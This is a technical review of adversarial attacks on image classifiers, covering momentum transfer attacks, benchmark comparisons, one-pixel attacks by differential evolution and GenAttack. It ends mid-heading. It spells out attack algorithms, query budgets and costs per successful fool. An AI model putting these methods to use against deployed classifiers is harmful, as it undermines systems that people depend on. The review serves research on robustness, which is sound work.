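Since about 2022, much of the work on transfer has focused on flatness. The loss is flat around an adversarial example if small changes to the image barely change the loss. The target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but doesn't match it exactly, so an example on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the corresponding peak on the target, whereas one on a broad plateau is likely to still have a high loss.

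Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, tested whether flatter examples transfer better, using nine attacks based on momentum or a related method. They built examples from 100 images on each of two surrogates, sampled 100 points around each example, and measured how much the loss varied there and how steeply it changed. MI-FGSM's examples were the least flat by both measures and transferred worst. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM had a loss slope of 0.44 and an average success rate of 58.3%, compared with 0.06 and 94.0% for their own method. Flatter examples transferred better overall, with rank correlations between transfer and the two measures, computed from the published figures, of between −0.87 and −0.95.

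This doesn't show that momentum works by finding flat regions, because the comparison left out I-FGSM. Flatness also didn't predict some of the differences in success rate. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) had almost as low a slope as the best method but succeeded only 79.6% of the time. Another attack, with a slope five times as steep as RAP's, succeeded 83.9% of the time.

Theorists also disagree about flatness. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced one of the leading flatness attacks, but acknowledged that its evidence linking flatness to transfer was experimental, with no theoretical analysis. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2023) derived a bound on transfer that challenges the belief that flatter examples transfer better. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*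 (2025) found that flatness does help once the attacker has controlled the difference between surrogate and target. In practice, an attack can also find a very flat region where the loss is too low to fool any model. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) treats keeping the loss high while flattening it as a central difficulty.

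### What the successors change

Most successors to MI-FGSM keep its running sum and change the gradient added to it. In the formulas below, norm(v) is v divided by its L1 norm, so the MI-FGSM update is gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + norm(∇J(xₜ, y)).

**Nesterov look-ahead.** Lin and colleagues first move the image in the direction of the existing sum and compute the gradient there:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + norm(∇J(xₜ + α · μ · gₜ, y))

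The attack will move in the direction of its accumulated momentum anyway, so it can use the gradient at the look-ahead point to correct the step before taking it. This requires no extra gradient computations.

**Variance tuning.** Wang and He adjust the gradient using others from the surrounding area. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues writes the method as

V(x) = average of ∇J(x′, y) over points x′ near x, minus ∇J(x, y)

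gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + norm(∇J(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ))

In this form, the two terms inside the brackets add up to the average gradient over the neighbourhood, which smooths out features that exist only at one point. The attacker estimates this average by sampling. Qiu and colleagues used 20 samples, so each step needed about 20 times as many gradients as in MI-FGSM.

**Enhanced momentum.** In their 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues also average several gradients, but they take the samples along a line through the current image, in the direction of the previous average:

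ḡₜ = (1/N) · Σ ∇J(xₜ + cᵢ · ḡₜ₋₁, y)

The coefficients cᵢ are evenly spaced over a fixed interval, and the average ḡₜ replaces the single gradient in the momentum update.

*Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) extends gradient accumulation from successive steps to the spatial domain of the image. Combined with other techniques, the method fooled advanced defences 88.2% of the time on average, but this figure doesn't isolate the contribution of spatial momentum.

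**Gradient-norm penalty.** The flat-maxima paper of 2023 changes the goal of the search. Its attack, PGN, maximises

J(x′, y) − λ · ‖∇J(xᵢ, y)‖₂

where xᵢ is a random point near the adversarial example x′ and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A small gradient means a flat loss. Following this objective exactly would require second derivatives, so PGN approximates them from the difference between two gradients. Qiu and colleagues instead look for a neighbourhood with a high average loss and a low standard deviation, and they concentrate on its worst points. They reuse gradients from earlier steps to find those points at no extra cost.

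**Adaptive step sizes.** Two recent methods replace the sign function, which moves a pixel by a full step however weak the evidence for that direction. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, from December 2025, divides each entry of the running sum by a measure of its recent size:

vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √(vₜ₊₁ + δ))

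The operations apply to each pixel value separately, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 0, the fraction is the sign of the sum, and the method becomes MI-FGSM. In the earlier two-pixel example, the running sum for the second pixel was 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. MI-FGSM moved that pixel by 1 each time. With β = 0.5 and a constant αₜ of 1, the adaptive version moves it by about 1.4, 0.5, 1.3 and 0.7.

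Tao and colleagues start from the fact that taking the sign of an entry is the same as multiplying it by 1/|gₜ₊₁|. This multiplier grows as the entry shrinks, so the attack keeps taking full steps even near a maximum. Their method never lets the multiplier increase:

dₜ = min(1/|gₜ₊₁|, dₜ₋₁)

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + αₜ · dₜ · gₜ₊₁)

With adversarial examples made on ResNet-50, this raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16 and from 12.5% to 13.4% on a vision transformer. The step size αₜ was also two to four times MI-FGSM's, so part of the gain may come from a larger change to the image.

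### What the changes gain

The December 2025 paper tested many of these methods on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 8/255, half the usual one. The table gives the success rates on Inception v3 and two vision transformers, ViT-S and Swin-T. The last column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of the altered and original images. A higher value means a more noticeable change.

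| Attack | Inception v3 | ViT-S | Swin-T | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.6 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 11.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8 | 17.4 | 25.9 | 30.3 |
| Nesterov look-ahead | 38.1 | 17.8 | 27.4 | 31.6 |
| MI-FGSM with adaptive matrix | 38.4 | 18.4 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| Enhanced momentum | 47.4 | 22.1 | 35.2 | 43.4 |
| Variance tuning | 48.4 | 25.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| PGN | 59.5 | 32.3 | 44.8 | 56.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 62.8 | 35.5 | 49.5 | 60.7 |
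| Qiu and colleagues, with adaptive matrix | 64.5 | 36.5 | 52.2 | 63.5 |

The adaptive matrix adds only one or two points to MI-FGSM, with about the same running time. Sampling the neighbourhood helps much more but takes longer. The attack by Qiu and colleagues took 288 seconds in a timing test that MI-FGSM finished in 21.

The attacks that transfer better are almost always more visible, even though every attack had the same L∞ budget. The size explanation predicts this for the successors as well as for momentum. But visibility doesn't guarantee transfer. RAP had an FID of 68.0, higher than any attack in the table, but fooled Inception v3 only 50.3% of the time.

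### The February 2026 benchmark

Researchers usually test new attacks against baselines and settings of their own choosing, which makes their claims hard to compare. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common conditions. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate for most untargeted attacks, including all the gradient-based ones. The perturbation budget was 16/255, spread over ten steps of 1.6/255, and the test set contained 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images.

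The targets were three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The defences included an adversarially trained model and DiffPure, which uses an image generator to remove the attack's changes before classification. The average in the table covers these twelve targets and ResNet-50 itself. MEF is a later form of the attack by Qiu and colleagues. OPS, from 2025, computes gradients on many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image.

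| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 8.7 | 27.7 |
| FGSM | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 | 15.8 | 30.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| Nesterov look-ahead | 66.5 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 29.7 | 40.8 | 12.7 | 40.0 |
| Variance tuning | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 41.9 | 22.9 | 52.7 |
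| Enhanced momentum | 84.7 | 64.3 | 25.2 | 53.1 | 43.6 | 19.1 | 54.7 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 85.5 | 50.1 | 73.6 | 49.0 | 44.5 | 70.6 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 77.5 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 | 88.9 | 91.2 |

MI-FGSM tied for 21st among the 27 gradient-based attacks. Its 99.9% success rate on ResNet-50 raises its average. Without ResNet-50, MI-FGSM averages 33.1%, MEF 75.7% and OPS 90.4%. Momentum made almost no difference against the adversarially trained model, and single-step FGSM did better than MI-FGSM against DiffPure. The success rate counts every misclassified image, so the 40% on the adversarially trained model may include many images that the model would have misclassified without an attack.

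Tao and colleagues obtained similar figures from ResNet-50. MI-FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 59.4% of images and Inception v3 on 36.3%, while OPS reached 98% on both. MI-FGSM's low rank is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the benchmark.

Many newer methods did no better than old ones. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that the benchmark lists after variance tuning, ten had a lower average than variance tuning. One of them, AI-FGTM, which combines momentum with Adam, averaged 36.3%, lower than MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons. They found the same problem among attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient. Some of these failed to beat an older method of the same kind because their developers had left out relevant baselines. Other developers compared their transformations with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker than image transformations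 and so make a new one look better than it is.

Methods for combining surrogates show a similar pattern. With four convolutional surrogates, simple fusion averaged 66.8%. Only two of the seven more elaborate methods in the comparison did better, one by 0.3 points. Tao and colleagues also found that MI-FGSM with equally weighted logits transferred slightly better than two methods designed to improve on it.

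The benchmark is limited because it gives each attack the same number of steps, even though a step with 20 samples takes far more computation than a step of MI-FGSM. Some of the attacks that lost to variance tuning may have used much less computation than it did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report computation, but their own rankings don't adjust for it. The first author, Xiaosen Wang, also helped to design variance tuning, enhanced momentum and PGN, although MEF and OPS, which rank higher, came from other groups.

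MI-FGSM is thus no longer a strong attack on its own, but it remains a standard component. The benchmark uses it to turn a method's gradients into steps unless the method has its own optimiser. Adding random resizing and padding, one of the earliest image transformations, to MI-FGSM raises the average from 38.3% to 49.6%. Beating MI-FGSM alone is now weak evidence that a new attack is competitive.

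### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

The 2018 experiments used only convolutional networks, which analyze an image by combining the outputs of small local filters. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. In the benchmark, MI-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 fooled the other convolutional networks on 37.4% to 57.9% of images, but the transformers on only 14.5% to 28.1%. The plain ViT was the hardest to fool. Although success rates on the transformers were low, momentum still roughly doubled I-FGSM's rate on all four.

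More surrogates help, even when all of them are convolutional. Simple fusion of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 raised the success rate to 32.2% on ViT and 65.3% on Swin. Better use of a single surrogate helped more. With ResNet-50 alone, MEF reached 68.4% on ViT and OPS reached 90.6%. The difference in architecture therefore protects less than the MI-FGSM results suggest.

Targeted attacks have also improved, although their success against defences varies by defence. In the benchmark, they run for 300 steps instead of ten. The attack with the highest average, which learns a sequence of image transformations as it runs, made VGG-16 return the chosen label for 80.5% of images and ViT return it for 41.5%. It also succeeded on 86.8% of images against HGD, a defence that filters noise out of the image, but on fewer than 3% against each of the other four defences. OPS did worse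 than this attack on every undefended model, but it succeeded on 45.2% of images against the adversarially trained model and on between 36.3% and 70.0% against the other defences.

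## How does differential evolution find a single pixel that changes the label?

A momentum attack changes nearly every pixel by a small amount. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) instead let the attacker change only one pixel, but by any amount. They tested this score-based attack on three networks that classify CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The attack changed the label of 22.6% to 35.2% of the standard test images that the networks had classified correctly. It succeeded two to three times as often on a noisier set of images.

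A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours. That makes about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes, too many for an attacker to query them all. Su and colleagues searched among them with differential evolution (DE), a general-purpose method that Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published in 1997.

### Breeding a better pixel

Each candidate is a list of five numbers, (x, y, R, G, B), giving a pixel's position and its red, green and blue values. The search has five steps:

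1. The attacker draws 400 random candidates. All positions are equally likely, and the colour values come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
2. For each place in the population, the attacker picks three candidates at random and combines them into a child.
3. The attacker applies each child to the original image, queries the target and records the child's fitness.
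4. Each child competes only with the parent that holds the same place in the population, and the fitter of the two stays.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 for at most 100 generations.

If the three random candidates are a, b and c, the child is

child = a + F · (b − c)

where F, set to 0.5, scales the difference. Take a = (10, 12, 200, 40, 60), b = (20, 8, 120, 90, 30) and c = (14, 16, 100, 50, 70). The difference b − c is (6, −8, 20, 40, −40), and half of it is (3, −4, 10, 20, −20). The child is therefore (13, 8, 210, 60, 40), a slightly brighter red pixel a few columns and rows away from a's.

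Suppose that, in an untargeted attack, the parent in that place gives the true label a probability of 70% and the child lowers it to 62%. The child replaces the parent. If the child had raised the probability to 75%, the attacker would have discarded it. The child inherits nothing from this parent because Su and colleagues left out crossover, a step in which many versions of DE copy some of the parent's numbers into the child. Since each child competes with only one parent, a single strong candidate can't fill the population with its offspring, and the search can keep exploring several parts of the image.

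The differences between candidates set the step size. Early on, the candidates are spread across the image, so b − c is usually large. As they gather around a few promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search becomes more local. The attacker also has to round fractional positions and bring out-of-range values back into the valid range.

Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign between b and c, where standard DE has a minus. The plus must be a misprint, because it would turn the example's child into (27, 24, 310, 110, 110), with a red value above the maximum of 255. Initial positions in a CIFAR-10 image average 16.5, so children would average 16.5 + 0.5 · (16.5 + 16.5) = 33, just outside the image. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018) print the plus again in a follow-up, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, but describe the step in words as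 the scaled difference between two candidates.

Fitness depends on the attack's goal. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it is the probability of the desired label, and the search stops early if this probability exceeds 50%. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it is the probability of the true label, and the search stops early if this probability falls below 5%.

### Why the two CIFAR-10 results differ

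Su and colleagues ran the attack on ImageNet, the original CIFAR-10 test set, and a version of that test set from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The Kaggle version has 300,000 images, including some that are rotated, clipped or blurred and some with random bad pixels. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Images and goal | All Convolutional | Network in Network | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
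|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, untargeted | 68.7 | 72.9 | 63.5 | – |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, targeted | 19.8 | 23.2 | 17.1 | – |
| Original CIFAR-10, untargeted | 22.6 | 35.2 | 31.4 | – |
| Original CIFAR-10, targeted | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 | – |
| ImageNet, untargeted | – | – | – | 16.0 |

The untargeted success rate on the Kaggle images was inferred from nine targeted attacks on each image, one for every wrong label. An image counted as a success if any of the nine worked. Having nine searches per image could inflate the rate, but on the original test set, where untargeted attacks were also run directly, the inferred rates (22.7%, 32.0% and 30.3%) were close to the direct ones or slightly lower. The inference therefore doesn't explain why success was so much higher on Kaggle.

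Su and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the images. The networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner originals, so changing the label with a single pixel meant overcoming a larger margin. They also attacked only correctly classified images from the original set, but every image they drew from Kaggle. For the Kaggle images, they treated the network's own prediction as the true label, even when it was wrong. Many of the Kaggle successes therefore aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the network had already misclassified the image.

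The misclassified images can explain only a small part of the gap. The All Convolutional network got 13.1% of the Kaggle images wrong. Even if the attack succeeded on all of them, it must have succeeded on about 64% of the rest to reach 68.7% overall. The same calculation gives at least 69% for Network in Network and 57% for VGG-16. Su and colleagues also slightly changed the structure of two networks between the experiments and did not test the effect of each difference separately.

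*Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) used the same DE settings on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and reported success rates of 33% on a ResNet and 59% on LeNet, a small early network. These lower figures are the better guide to how often one pixel changes a correct label, and they cast doubt on the 2017 paper's remark that one pixel is enough for most natural images.

Success also depended on the classes involved. In the Kaggle experiment, the attack often changed a label from cat to dog but rarely from cat to car. The number of successes between two classes was usually similar in both directions, as one would expect if many images lie near a shared boundary. There were exceptions, such as ships in the original images, which were often relabelled as aeroplanes although the reverse seldom happened. One dog image could be given any of the nine other labels, each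 with a different pixel change.

The ImageNet test used only 150 images and one network, AlexNet. The attack changed the label of 16.04% of the images, and the new label had an average probability of only 22.9%. These images have 51,529 pixels, about 50 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but the search kept its limit of about 40,000 queries, which is too few to try every position even once.

### The cost in queries

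On average, a search took 12,400 queries on Network in Network, 16,000 on the All Convolutional network, 20,000 on VGG-16 and 25,600 on AlexNet. Su and colleagues describe these as the evaluations needed to produce adversarial images, and the averages must cover only successful searches. About 80% of targeted searches on the All Convolutional network failed, and a failed search runs to its limit of 40,000 queries, so including failures would have raised that network's average above 32,000.

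An attacker also has to pay for failed searches. On AlexNet, the 16% of searches that succeed take 25,600 queries and the 84% that fail take 40,000. That averages about 37,700 queries per image attacked, or 235,000 per image fooled. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that Clarifai once charged, each success would cost about $560.

In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) reran the AlexNet attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a standard DE program and the same limit of 40,000 queries. The success rate was 15.4%, which supports the original figure with a much larger sample. But the successful searches averaged only 3,871 queries, and half of them took fewer than 800. The stopping rule probably explains much of the difference from 25,600. Su and colleagues kept searching until the true label's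 probability fell below 5%, which can be long after the label has changed.

The attack thus changes the label of most vulnerable images early, and it uses most of its queries on images whose label never changes. The rerun used an average of 34,420 queries per image across all 1,000 images.

### How much does evolution add?

Su and colleagues compared DE with a random search, which repeatedly gives a random pixel a random colour and checks the label. Random search succeeded on 49.7% of the Kaggle images for the All Convolutional network, 41.7% for Network in Network and 15.6% for VGG-16. DE's success rates were 19, 31 and 48 percentage points higher.

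These gains are hard to interpret because the paper describes the budget in two ways. One sentence gives random search 100 attempts per image, while another gives both methods 80,000 evaluations, which also doesn't match the 40,000 that DE's settings allow in a single run. The gains measure what evolution contributes if both methods had the same budget, but if random search had only 100 attempts, part of DE's advantage came from using far more queries per image. In either case, pixels that change the label must be fairly common for two of the networks and much rarer for VGG-16.

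The experiments of Roith and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because every method had the same query limit, which was 10,000 on Inception v3 and VGG-16 and 40,000 on AlexNet. Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues used, estimates gradients from noisy copies of the image. The (1+1) search keeps one candidate, changes it at random and retains the better version. Consensus-based optimisation (CBO) moves a population of candidates towards an average that gives fitter candidates more weight, and adds random noise.

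| Search method | Inception v3, success (%) | VGG-16, success (%) | AlexNet, success (%) | AlexNet, mean queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1,417 |
| (1+1) search | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 561 |
| CBO | 7.5 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 3,475 |
| DE | 7.1 | 11.1 | 15.4 | 3,871 |

The (1+1) search's low query count is misleading because it succeeded mainly on easy images. DE and CBO fooled more images, including harder ones that raised their average query counts. The two were about equally successful, so DE's formula doesn't seem essential, and having a population spread over the image may matter more.

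NES did worst even though it works well when an attacker may change every pixel. The loss in a one-pixel attack has little structure for a gradient estimate to follow, because moving to the next pixel can change the result abruptly, while moving slightly within a pixel changes nothing. In this study, NES normally sampled with a noise scale of 0.001 of the image's width. A pixel in an image 224 pixels wide is more than four times that size, so most samples would have landed on the pixel where they started, whereas DE can jump across the image in one step.

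On small images, the attacker may not need evolution. Roith and colleagues point out that restricting each colour channel to its two extremes leaves only eight colours per pixel. Trying all eight at every pixel takes about 401,000 queries on a 224-by-224 image, but 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 on a CIFAR-10 image. That is fewer queries than Su and colleagues' average successful search used, and the same queries would test all nine wrong labels. The full search would miss any image whose label changes only with an intermediate colour.

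### Three, five or more pixels

To change several pixels, the attacker joins one group of five numbers per pixel into a single candidate. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a candidate for three pixels has 15 numbers, because each pixel needs two coordinates and three colour values. The DE formula stays the same, but the search now has to find several positions and colours that work together.

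On Kaggle CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues reached untargeted success rates of 86.5% with three pixels and 86.3% with five. The targeted rates were 40.6% and 44.0%, about twice the rate for one pixel. The results for three and five pixels may be so close because the two tests used different networks. According to the paper's text, both tests used the All Convolutional network, but according to the caption of its results table, the five-pixel test used Network in Network.

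Changing more pixels can also make the attack harder to see. On CIFAR-10, a successful one-pixel attack changed each colour channel by 123 to 145 units on average, roughly half the full range, so the altered pixel could be conspicuous. In their 2018 follow-up, Su and colleagues spread the change over five pixels and added a term to the fitness function that penalised its total size. The average change per channel fell to 15 to 23 units, and untargeted attacks succeeded 61.3% to 78.2% of the time on the same three types of network. On AlexNet, changing five pixels changed the label of 31.9% of ImageNet images, about twice the rate for one pixel. Su and colleagues also tried several forms of crossover, including passing on only a parent's pixel positions or only its colours.

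Changing only one pixel is still a severe restriction. Su and colleagues compared attacks on Network in Network, and theirs succeeded on 35.2% of original CIFAR-10 images. An earlier local-search attack succeeded on 97.9% by changing about 33 pixels, and FGSM succeeded on 93.7% by changing all 1,024.

### Why can one pixel change the label?

One-pixel attacks don't fit well with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise from many tiny effects adding up. Changing one pixel's three colour channels by 123 units each gives a total change of 369, while changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one unit each gives 3,072. In a linear model with weights of equal size, the one-pixel change would have about an eighth of the effect. It can succeed only if the image is already close to a decision boundary or the network is unusually sensitive to that pixel. Su and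 colleagues concluded that accumulation over many pixels may not be necessary to explain why networks are so sensitive.

Vargas and Su followed the pixel's influence through a ResNet. In a convolutional layer, the output of each filter is called a feature map. For layer i, they compared the feature maps of the original image, FMᵢ,ₖ, with those of the altered one, FM′ᵢ,ₖ, and took the largest difference over all filters k:

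PMᵢ = maxₖ (FMᵢ,ₖ − FM′ᵢ,ₖ)

The result, called a propagation map, has one value for each location in the layer. In a successful attack, the difference began at one small spot and spread from layer to layer until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

But spreading doesn't explain success, because many failed changes spread just as far. One failed change faded almost to nothing by the last layer. Another spread at least as strongly as the successful one and cut the network's confidence from 99% to 52%. A third spread similarly but lowered confidence only from 100% to 99%. The average differences for 318 successful and 682 failed attacks looked nearly the same, except that the failed changes tended to lie further from the centre of the image. The maps show how a local change can reach the whole network, but not why the network chooses another label.

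In a second experiment, Vargas and Su tested how much the pixel's position matters. They took each successful change from 5,000 images and applied it to a different pixel, without a new search. The table gives the percentage of these moved changes that still fooled the network.

| New position | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight adjacent pixels | 33.1 | 31.3 |
| A random pixel anywhere in the image | 4.9 | 3.1 |

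A neighbouring pixel was about seven to ten times as likely to work as a random one. Vargas and Su concluded that the vulnerability lies in receptive fields rather than individual pixels. A receptive field is the patch of the image that feeds into a given unit of the network. Neighbouring pixels share many receptive fields, so changing either one disturbs many of the same units. Changing a neighbouring pixel worked at almost the same rate on both networks, although the original attack succeeded much more often on LeNet.

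The evidence for receptive fields is only suggestive. Two thirds of the attacks failed when the change was moved to a neighbouring pixel, so the exact pixel still matters. Neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object, which could make them similarly important to a classifier of any design. Both networks in the test were convolutional, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Vargas and Su also suggested that the altered pixel draws the network's attention away from the features that normally decide the label, but they did not test this.

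Whatever its cause, the clustering helps DE. Once a candidate lands near a vulnerable pixel, the small differences within a converging population can lead to other vulnerable pixels nearby. The results for random positions also make the smaller of the two random-search budgets plausible. If each attempt had a 3% chance of succeeding on every vulnerable image, 100 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The chance surely varies from image to image, so the true figure would be lower.

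### Robustness to one pixel and to small changes everywhere

A network that resists small changes to every pixel may still be vulnerable to a large change in one. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) therefore proposed testing networks with two black-box attacks. The few-pixel attack, which has an L0 limit, can change 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels by any amount, while the threshold attack, which has an L∞ limit, can change every pixel value by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 units.

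Kotyan and Vargas compared DE with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which draws candidates from a probability distribution and reshapes it around the fitter ones. On a ResNet, DE did better with one pixel, succeeding on 24% of images to CMA-ES's 12%, but slightly worse with ten, at 79% to 85%. In the threshold attack with a limit of 1, DE succeeded on only 5% of images and CMA-ES on 33%. A threshold candidate has 3,072 numbers, compared with five for a one-pixel candidate, and they suggest that DE lets some of the 3,072 settle too early, so its success with one pixel doesn't carry over to attacks on the whole image.

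They then used CMA-ES to attack seven networks and three defences, with 100 CIFAR-10 images for each. The table shows some of the success rates, in percent.

| Network | 1 pixel | 10 pixels | All values, by up to 1 | All values, by up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 58 | 99 | 44 | 100 |
| Network in Network | 18 | 90 | 11 | 92 |
| WideResNet | 11 | 94 | 15 | 100 |
| DenseNet | 9 | 78 | 23 | 74 |
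| CapsNet | 21 | 57 | 13 | 97 |
| ResNet | 12 | 85 | 33 | 83 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 22 | 86 | 3 | 57 |

Adversarial training on examples with an L∞ limit protected the ResNet only against that kind of change. The success rate of the smallest threshold attack fell from 33% to 3%, but the one-pixel attack succeeded at least as often as before. By contrast, CapsNet, which replaces ordinary units with groups called capsules, was the most resistant to ten-pixel attacks, but the largest threshold attack fooled it on 97% of images.

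The two attacks had almost the same success rate on the ResNet at their largest settings, yet about 17% of images were vulnerable to one but not the other. The individual rates are rough, since on another sample the one-pixel rate was higher on all seven networks, including 29% instead of 12% on the ResNet.

Kotyan and Vargas leave out L2 because it allows large changes to concentrate in part of the picture. They show an altered image that a person can't recognise, although its L2 distance from the original is only 356. They give the maximum L2 distance for changing one pixel as 765, but that is the sum of three channel changes of 255. The correct maximum is 255 · √3, or about 442, which is still more than 356, so their example holds.

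### What recent studies show about newer networks

Later few-pixel attacks have mainly reduced the number of queries. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* introduced OPPSLA, which uses a set of training images to write a short program for attacking a given classifier. The program often needs about a tenth as many queries as earlier attacks, and the attacker can reuse it on other classifiers, whereas DE starts over on every image.

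Other methods allow more pixels. *Sparse-RS* (2020) uses random search. Limited to 10,000 queries, it beat other few-pixel attacks on ImageNet, including one allowed 600,000. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023) used evolutionary search to reduce both the number of altered pixels and the size of the change. Two other attacks from the same year, Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO, also use differential evolution.

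In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 32 studies published between October 2017 and February 2026. Almost all the evidence came from convolutional networks, often tested on small images such as those in CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits in MNIST. They found virtually no standardised measurements for vision transformers or for the image encoders of models that handle both pictures and text. They caution that this gap is not evidence that newer designs are safer or more vulnerable. The studies also used different images, networks and settings, so their success rates can't be used to rank the attacks.

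The 2025 rerun by Roith and colleagues attacked older networks. DE succeeded on 15.4% of images with AlexNet, from 2012, 11.1% with VGG-16 and 7.1% with Inception v3. The query limit for VGG-16 and Inception v3 was a quarter of AlexNet's, but this probably explains only part of the decline, since half the successes on each network took fewer than 800 queries. Three networks are too few to establish that newer ones resist the attack better.

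The nearest result for a transformer comes from *GreedyPixel* (2025), which kept a high success rate on ViT-Base. The attack changes pixels one at a time but can change more than one. When it had no access to the target's internals, it was less effective on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because its query limit let it change only some of the pixels in a large image.

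## How many queries do evolutionary attacks on the whole image need?

The one-pixel attack evolves lists of five numbers, while an evolutionary attack on the whole image has to choose a change for each of the roughly 150,000 values in a standard ImageNet photograph. Even so, the best-known attack of this kind makes an ImageNet model output a label the attacker chose with a median of about 11,000 queries, and later attacks that accept any wrong label often succeed within a few hundred. Comparisons with simpler searches suggest that most of the reduction in queries comes from the kinds of change an attack tries, and that keeping a population of candidates contributes less.

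### GenAttack, step by step

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used a genetic algorithm for targeted, score-based attacks with an L∞ budget. A genetic algorithm builds each new candidate by mixing the values of two parents and altering the result at random, whereas differential evolution adds scaled differences between candidates. The search holds only six candidates at a time:

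1. The attacker makes six copies of the original image and adds random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. The attacker queries the target with each copy and computes its fitness. If the fittest copy gets the desired label, the search ends.
3. The fittest copy, called the elite, passes unchanged into the next generation.
4. For each of the other five places, the attacker draws two parents at random, favouring fitter ones. The child takes each pixel value from one parent or the other.
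5. The attacker adds more noise to some of the child's values and clips any that lie further than ε from the original.
6. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 5 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

If p is the probability that the target gives to the desired label, the fitness is

F = log p − log(sum of the probabilities of all other labels)

Alzantot and colleagues included the second term to reward lowering the other labels' probabilities. But all the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum in that term is 1 − p, and F ranks candidates exactly as p would. The logarithms change only the spacing between fitness values. Raising p from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the fitness, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, so small gains early in the attack raise the fitness considerably.

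The spacing matters in step 4, where a softmax turns fitness into the chance of becoming a parent:

P(i) = exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Fⱼ/τ)

A lower temperature τ makes the best candidates more likely to be chosen as parents. With τ = 1, a candidate at 2% is about twice as likely to be chosen as one at 1%.

The printed formula for mixing the parents can wrongly favor the weaker one. It gives the first parent a share F₁/(F₁ + F₂) of the pixel values, but F is negative whenever p is below 50%. Parents with p = 1% and 2% have fitness −4.6 and −3.9, so the weaker one would supply 54% of the child. The paper also calls the shares selection probabilities, so the intended shares are probably the softmax values, which would give the weaker parent 33% with τ = 1.

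For ImageNet, the attack has two refinements. It evolves a coarse noise image, apparently 96 pixels on a side instead of 299, and stretches it over the photograph, which leaves about a tenth as many values to search. It also reduces the mutation when the search gets stuck. Each value mutates with probability ρ, by at most a fraction α of the budget:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 · 0.9ⁿ),  α = max(0.15, 0.4 · 0.9ⁿ)

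n is the number of times the elite has gone 100 generations without improving. The two refinements together cut the median number of queries on Inception v3 from 97,493 to 11,081.

### The comparison with ZOO

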